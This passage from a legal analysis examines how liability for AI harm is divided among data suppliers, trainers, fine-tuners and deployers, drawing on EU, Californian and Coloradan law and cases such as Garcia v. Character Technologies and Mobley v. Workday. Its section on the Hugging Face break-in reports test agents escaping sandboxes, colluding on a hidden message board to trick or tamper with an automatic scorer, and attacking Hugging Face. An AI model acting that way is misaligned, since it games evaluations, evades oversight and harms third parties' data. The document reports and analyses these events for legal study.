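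In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with claims that require fault. It included rules on disclosure and a presumption linking a defendant's fault to what the AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The patient's claim against the hospital therefore depends on her country's negligence law.

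### Recourse, small firms and open source

Liability under the directive is joint and several, so the patient can claim the whole loss from any liable company. The company that pays can then seek the others' shares from them under rules that each country sets.

The law makes an exception for small software makers. Suppose the fine-tuner builds in a unit converter from a ten-person company, and a bug in the converter causes the overdose. If the fine-tuner had agreed by contract not to seek recourse, it bears the whole loss. The exception only blocks the fine-tuner's claim, so the patient can still sue the small company directly. Courts include linked companies when they measure a company's size, so a large corporation can't put its risky software in a tiny subsidiary to qualify for the exception.

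The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A university that gives away a model is not liable for it, but a company that builds the model into a product is liable and has nobody from whom to recover the damages it pays. The directive is harder to apply to a company that releases weights for free to attract paying customers. It generally covers products given away in the course of business. It also covers software supplied in exchange for personal data, for most uses of that data.

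### California and Colorado

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law closes one route to a responsibility gap without itself making anyone liable. The fine-tuner could not blame the assistant, but it could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that the hospital was more at fault.

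Colorado's much broader 2024 AI law would have required developers and deployers to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado scales back AI law with targeted implications for health care* (2026) explains that the replacement law, signed on 14 May 2026, drops that duty. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

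Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers must tell deployers about intended uses, known risks and important updates. Deployers must tell people that they use such a system and, after an unfavourable decision, explain its role and offer a human review where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training, access to the evidence and the power to overrule the system. Medsker and Virmani recommend much the same, but they also recommend giving reviewers enough time, which the law does not mention. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties.

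In discrimination lawsuits under existing law, courts must divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. If a bank uses a loan-scoring tool as advertised and it discriminates, the bank and the developer may both have to pay. If a landlord uses the same tool to choose tenants against the developer's instructions, the developer is not liable. The law also voids contracts that shift the cost of one company's discrimination onto the other, so a powerful developer cannot make its customers pay for discrimination it caused.

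The definition of a developer is less satisfactory. It excludes a company whose component ends up in such a system without the company's "actual knowledge". This protects innocent suppliers, but it also rewards suppliers that avoid asking what their customers are building.

The law would do little in the dosing case, because an overdose is not discrimination and the disclosure duties mostly do not apply to hospitals in Colorado or to medical devices under federal oversight. The patient would have to sue under ordinary tort law.

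### Dividing a loss of 1,000,000

Suppose the patient's loss is 1,000,000 and a court finds all four companies negligent. It assigns 30% of the fault to the data supplier, 10% to the trainer, 40% to the fine-tuner and 20% to the hospital. The data supplier is insolvent and can pay nothing, so someone else has to bear its 300,000 share.

Under several liability, each company owes only its own share and the patient bears the missing part. Under joint and several liability, the company that pays her in full claims contribution from the others. The result depends on what happens to the insolvent company's share:

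| Rule | Patient's uncompensated loss | Trainer | Fine-tuner | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 300,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Joint and several; hospital pays first and bears the missing share | 0 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| Joint and several; solvent companies split the missing share by fault | 0 | 142,857 | 571,429 | 285,714 |
| Joint and several; fine-tuner bears the missing share | 0 | 100,000 | 700,000 | 200,000 |

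Several liability matches each defendant's payment to its fault, but if the data supplier is insolvent, the victim, who did nothing wrong, loses the supplier's share. Joint and several liability can instead be unfair to a defendant. If the trainer were the only solvent company, it would have to pay the full 1,000,000 despite having only 10% of the fault.

Joint and several liability resembles extended JCE, under which someone with a small part can be held responsible for everything. But it applies only to a company that a court has already found liable for its own conduct, so it never reaches the second data supplier. It allocates the risk of insolvency without attributing the data supplier's conduct to the trainer. A company that pays more than its share can also recover the excess through contribution if the others can pay, whereas a murder conviction cannot be passed on.

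The best argument for the last row of the table is that the fine-tuner chose the data supplier and could have asked it for proof of insurance, while the trainer and the hospital may never have heard of the supplier. The European directive has much the same effect, because the manufacturer of the final product is liable for defective components that it built in. This approach works less well when the fine-tuner itself is insolvent, which is quite possible for a start-up. The directive allows but does not require countries to set up compensation schemes for victims who cannot recover from anybody.

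Some states combine the two rules. California normally makes negligent defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. If 600,000 of the patient's loss were economic, she would lose 30% of the remaining 400,000 and collect 880,000. Colorado generally uses several liability but makes people jointly liable if they deliberately pursue a common plan to commit a wrong. This exception, which is close to the common purpose of JCE, would not apply to the four companies, but it could apply to the head of the fine-tuning company and the hospital manager who forged safety records together.

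Market-share liability addresses cases in which a plaintiff cannot identify which manufacturer made the product that harmed her. In *Sindell* (1980), a woman had developed tumours after her mother took the drug DES during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not show which one had made her mother's pills. California's highest court allowed her to sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each would owe damages in proportion to its share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

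This rule cannot divide the loss among the four companies, because everyone knows what each of them did. The rule would be useful if three suppliers had sold the same faulty dosing file and the fine-tuner had not recorded which one it bought from. If their market shares were 50%, 30% and 20%, they would owe 150,000, 90,000 and 60,000 of the 300,000. If liability was several and the largest supplier was insolvent, the patient would not recover that supplier's 150,000.

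Two of those three suppliers would owe money for an overdose they did not cause. This was easier to defend in *Sindell*, where the drug had many victims and each company's payments would roughly match the total harm it had done. With only one patient, the payments would not match the harm, so the result is much less fair. The rule also depends on every defendant having sold the same harmful product. If a court counted everyone who sells dosing dialogues, the second data supplier would pay merely for being in the market. Keeping purchase records is cheaper and fairer than dividing damages this way.

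### Effects on prices and quality

Rules for a supply chain also change what companies charge and how much they invest in quality. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* models this with one company that trains an AI model and two competing firms that pay to fine-tune it. Tougher price competition lowers prices but also reduces what the two firms earn from a better product, so they may invest less in fine-tuning. The paper predicts that policies promoting price competition help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive, and that subsidies for computing help only when those costs are low.

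In the model, policies that promote competition on quality always help consumers. They also raise the trainer's profits but reduce the fine-tuning firms' profits, so those firms would have a reason to oppose such policies.

The model leaves out injured patients, data suppliers and damages, so it cannot show which liability rule is best. Its mechanism is still relevant, because preparing data includes finding errors such as wrong units. If hospitals compare assistants only by price, a fine-tuner that checks every dose has higher costs than its rivals but wins no extra business. Publishing comparable test results would let it compete on safety. Liability would make it costlier for its rivals to skip the checks, provided they had enough money or insurance to pay a claim.

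## What court cases over AI harm show

Most lawsuits over harm from AI rely on older law, such as product liability, negligence and consumer protection, and few have reached a final judgment. In the United States, a defendant can ask the judge to dismiss a case at the outset. The judge then assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they could make the defendant liable. A plaintiff who gets past this stage still has to prove those allegations. A settlement establishes even less, because a company may pay to avoid a trial whether or not it was at fault.

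| Case | Role in the pipeline | How far it has gone |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Supplier of technology to a product maker | Judge let the claims against Google proceed (2025), then a settlement (2026) |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Vendor acting for a deployer | Preliminary rulings for the plaintiff (2024 and 2025) |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Deployer | Ruling for the customer (2024) |
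| *Kneschke v. LAION* | Dataset maker | Two rulings for LAION, on copyright only (2024 and 2025) |
| Alien Chat, Shanghai | Individual developers | Convictions (2025), under appeal when last reported |
| *California v. OpenAI* | Trainer running its own agents | Allegations only (November 2026) |
| Nonprofits' suit | Several trainers at once | Allegations only (November 2026) |

### Google and Character.AI

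Character.AI is an app where users chat with invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, became absorbed in the app in 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025).

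Garcia alleged that the founders had developed a chatbot model called LaMDA while working at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. The founders left and launched their own product, which Google supplied with computing power from May 2023. Garcia argued that the app was defective because its characters seemed too much like real people, and many of the characters insisted that they were real.

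One of Garcia's claims treated Google as a component maker. In Florida, a component maker is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the company took a substantial part in building it into a product and this made the product defective. Conway ruled that Google would not have supplied a component if Character.AI had only used similar technology that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips, and Conway found these allegations sufficient at this stage. A Google spokesperson said the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025).

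On this reasoning, a trainer that only publishes its methods faces little risk of liability for what others build. A trainer that runs a customer's fine-tuning and helps adapt the model faces more risk, as it also does under the European product liability directive.

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character.AI's wrongdoing. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial assistance, so carelessly failing to notice it is not enough. Conway thought Google's internal research on LaMDA's dangers could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product. This inference is generous, because researchers who knew that people might read too much into LaMDA's answers did not necessarily know how another company had adapted the model or what protections it had added. Judges must draw inferences in the plaintiff's favour at this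 stage, but a jury might not have drawn this one.

In August 2024, about five months after Setzer died, Character.AI announced a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Google, which rehired both founders. The deal cannot have contributed to his death, though the companies' history makes it easy to treat them as one. Google objected that five of the eight claims against it lumped all the defendants together. Conway allowed the grouping because Garcia alleged that they had all worked on the product and because the complaint gave each of them adequate notice. That is reasonable while the companies still hold most of the evidence, but a jury would have had to consider what Google itself did.

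No jury will decide Garcia's case, because Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court papers do not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026). The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

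Character.AI declared bankruptcy that October. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) mentions serious revenue problems as well as the lawsuits, so the lawsuits may not have caused it. Whatever the cause, families who sue later may find that a claim against a solvent supplier is the only one worth much.

### Supplying a service that others misuse

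Conway used factors from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983) to decide what counts as substantial assistance. That case is probably the closest American civil law comes to extended JCE. Linda Hamilton kept the accounts for her partner, a burglar, and helped him sell what he stole. He killed a man who surprised him during a break-in. A federal appeals court held Hamilton liable for the death, although she was not there, because violence was a foreseeable result of the kind of crime she was helping with.

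The US Supreme Court has since made it hard to apply that reasoning to companies that serve the general public. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, which knew that the group used their platforms. The court ruled that the companies were not liable for aiding the attack, because they had given the group the same service as everybody else and had no particular connection with the attack. It required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". Under a looser standard, the companies might have been liable for every attack the group committed anywhere.

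*Cox v. Sony* (2026) limited liability further in copyright cases. Music companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 160,000 notices about customers sharing music illegally, and Cox had disconnected very few of those customers. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court held that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intends its service to be used for infringement, which plaintiffs can show by proving that it encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Knowing about particular offenders and continuing to serve them is not enough.

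Two American criminal cases, contrasted in Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, illustrate what tailoring means. Staff at the website Backpage rewrote prostitution advertisements to disguise them. Three Backpage officers were found guilty at trial, and two others pleaded guilty. FedEx shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated official warnings, but it treated the pharmacies like its other customers. Prosecutors dropped the FedEx case four days into the trial.

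Google falls between Twitter and Backpage. Conway distinguished it from Twitter because its services were not open to everyone and met Character.AI's "specific needs". But Google allegedly tailored its services to a customer, not to a crime as Backpage did. A court that followed *Cox* closely might not consider tailoring to a customer enough for liability. Nobody knows whether *Cox* would have changed the result in Florida, because it is a copyright ruling and the Florida case settled before it was decided.

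These rulings limit a company's liability for someone else's wrongdoing but do not excuse its own carelessness. In the dosing case, they would protect the trainer from a claim that it had aided the hospital, but not from a claim that it should have warned its customers. They would also protect the innocent second data supplier, which sold the same reliable dialogues to any buyer.

### Vendors and the companies that use them

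Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. All of them rejected him, and he sued Workday for discrimination. Workday replied that the employers made the hiring decisions. But American discrimination law also covers an employer's agents. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let Mobley proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the ruling among cases on deployers' responsibility for what an automated agent does.

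Lin's reason was that the employers had allegedly handed over part of their hiring, because the software rejected some applicants and recommended others. If a vendor in that position were not liable, there might be no legal remedy for discrimination in the screening. A company that only sells an employer a spreadsheet program does not take over any of the hiring. The agency theory therefore depends on what the vendor does, which is a better test than whether its product was used somewhere in the process. But Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

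A deployer is less able to blame the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The result seems obviously right, since the airline chose to put the chatbot on its website and could have checked what it told people. The tribunal did not have to decide whether another company had supplied a faulty model, or who should pay if it had.

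### A dataset maker sued over copyright

The German nonprofit LAION compiled a public collection of nearly six billion links to online images, with descriptions. It downloaded the images, including a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a picture agency's website, to check whether they matched their descriptions. Kneschke sued for breach of copyright. In September 2024 a Hamburg court ruled that German law permits such copying for scientific research. An appeal court agreed in December 2025 but allowed a further appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

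This is a copyright case about how LAION made the collection, so it does not establish what a data supplier owes to someone a model later injures. Still, the first court's reasoning about later use is relevant. Kneschke argued that LAION was not doing research because commercial companies had trained models on the collection. The court thought this made no difference and judged LAION by its own purpose and conduct, as a fair rule would judge the second data supplier.

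A case about faulty data would be more useful. In December 2023 LAION withdrew the collection after Stanford researchers found that it included links to suspected child abuse images, but LAION could not recall the copies that developers had already made. Kneschke's case did not concern this problem.

### Developers as criminal defendants

In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of a companion chatbot, Alien Chat, to prison for producing obscene material for profit, one for four years and the other for 18 months. ComplexDiscovery's *When AI Becomes Accomplice*, a trade publication's account of the case, reports that the chatbot had about 24,000 paying subscribers. Of 12,495 chat segments sampled from 150 of these subscribers, 3,618 (29%) were obscene under Chinese law.

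The best evidence of intent was the standing instructions the developers had written, which allowed the model to produce explicit sexual content and to be "unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". The developers said they had only wanted livelier conversations, and that the foreign models they used tended to produce explicit answers anyway. The appeal court postponed its hearing to get expert evidence on this. An expert could compare the same models' answers with and without the instructions, if the versions used at the time still exist.

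Some of the criticism resembles the debate about accomplices in war-crimes law. The law professor Yan Erpeng asked why "helpers" should be liable when prosecutors did not charge the users. But the court convicted the developers of producing the material themselves, so the conviction did not depend on a user having committed a crime. The developers' written instructions also make the case unlike most AI accidents, such as the dosing case, in which nobody told the assistant to recommend an overdose.

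American prosecutors have had less success when they could not prove such an aim. In 1980 a jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over a fire in a Pinto, although prosecutors argued that Ford knew the car's fuel tank was dangerous. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company testing it and charged the backup driver, who had been watching a video. She was at fault, but the decision also fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because the company had chosen to rely on one person's attention.

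Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation that may test how far accomplice law can reach. Before committing a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025, a man asked ChatGPT about his gun and when the student union was busiest. Sheppard (2026), in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, doubts that the investigation can lead to an accomplice conviction and compares the case with *Lauria* (1967). In that California case, a man who ran a telephone answering service knew that some customers were prostitutes but gave them no special help and had no special stake in their business. The court ruled that he had not joined in their crimes. OpenAI's developers could similarly argue that they gave the gunman no special help and had no special stake in his crime.

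In June 2026, Florida also filed a civil suit over the wider risks of ChatGPT against five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, personally (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Naming Altman could help assign responsibility if he made particular decisions that endangered people. If the claim depends only on his position, it faces the same objection as holding someone liable for belonging to a group.

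### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet. Some got out and attacked Hugging Face, the hub for sharing models and datasets, for about two and a half days. Hugging Face said they accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

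METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, sent two of its staff and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), which one of them, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), summarised under the same title. From 7 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 of them joined. In their written reasoning, they most often said they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to shared resources.

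This closely resembles an extended JCE case in that the agents had a common plan to cheat, and many of them went on to do something worse that grew out of it. It differs in that software cannot commit a crime, cheating on a test is not a crime, and no human at OpenAI is known to have shared the agents' plan. American federal law punishes people who intentionally access computers without permission, but nothing in METR's findings suggests that an employee intended the attack.

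Someone can still be responsible. In *Knoller*, a California case that Just Security describes, a woman took two large dogs through her apartment building unmuzzled, despite repeated warnings and about 30 incidents in which they had been out of control or threatened people or other dogs. The dogs killed a neighbour. She had not intended this, but a jury convicted her of murder, and the state's highest court held that awareness of endangering someone's life is enough for the mental element of murder. A break-in at a software company is far less serious, and OpenAI faces no such charge. In both cases, though, responsibility for something that acts on its own depends on what its keeper knew and did beforehand.

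California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes that kind of argument in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, without their usual safeguards, in a poorly supervised environment with known kinds of weakness. Removing safeguards for a test may be reasonable, since the purpose is to find out what a model can do, but the sandbox and the monitoring then have to work because they are the remaining checks.

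Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. If employees saw the signs and carried on, they may have been reckless, but if nobody looked, the company was at most negligent. Greenblatt mentions OpenAI's later disclosure that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. This activity would be strong evidence against the company if somebody there noticed it at the time. If investigators found it in the records only afterwards, it shows that better monitoring might have caught the problem.

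METR's investigation cannot settle the matter because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards. Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Foreseeability depends mainly on how many of these incidents OpenAI knew about before July. Later incidents are relevant to whether the danger continues, which matters because Bonta wants a court to order changes.

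A spokesperson for OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is a fair complaint about enforcement, but it is a weak legal defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Most other tugs had none either, but the court still held the owners liable, reasoning that the usual practice of a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

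Bonta's suit relies on California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, the second of which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Product liability would fit poorly because the models were still being tested and Hugging Face had not bought them. The financial penalties could be small. At $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, 80 violations would cost $400,000, although a court might count violations differently and reach a much larger total. Bonta also asks for restitution and the surrender of profits, but a court order on how OpenAI tests its models would probably have the greatest effect.

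### Suing several companies at once

Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the nonprofits, too, rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, and they cite warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

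The central claim is about something all five companies do. The leaders' warnings help show awareness of danger, but only in a general sense, as a robber knows that robberies can go wrong. A warning from one company's chief executive is not evidence of how another company tests its models. To win against a company, the nonprofits should have to show that its own conduct is unlawful. If one of the five had contained its agents securely and the others had not, stopping it because of their failures would be guilt by association.

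The nonprofits could answer that building such models is unlawful however carefully a company does it, because no known precaution is good enough. Each company would then be responsible for its own conduct, even though they all do the same thing. The nonprofits could also say that an order about future conduct does not blame anyone for past harm. Both answers are coherent, but the first requires a court to decide that an entire line of research is too dangerous to continue, based on evidence about harms that have not yet happened. California's case is easier to prove because it concerns one company and an actual break-in. OpenAI's reply to Bonta may even help the nonprofits, because they need to show that the problem is common to every major lab.

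### Harms that never reach a court

Court cases are a poor guide to how often AI systems cause harm or which part of the pipeline is usually at fault. To sue, an injured person has to know that an AI system was involved, find a lawyer and identify a defendant with money. Garcia had her son's conversations with the chatbot. A patient who receives the wrong dose may never learn that software recommended it, let alone that the error came from a data file. Small data suppliers may therefore appear in court less often than their share of the fault justifies, and Google and OpenAI more often.

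Cases that reach judgment are also unusual. In 1984 the legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that parties tend to settle when they can predict the result, so trials mostly involve disputes that could go either way. If so, the proportion of trials that AI companies win would be a poor measure of how strong the claims against them generally are. Confidential settlements make the strength of claims even harder to judge. The amount Google agreed to pay, if it agreed to pay any, might have indicated how seriously its lawyers took the component claim.

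These seven cases come from several legal systems and involve very different harms, so counting wins and losses would be meaningless. None has yet required a court to divide one loss among a data supplier, a trainer, a fine-tuner and a deployer that were each partly at fault.
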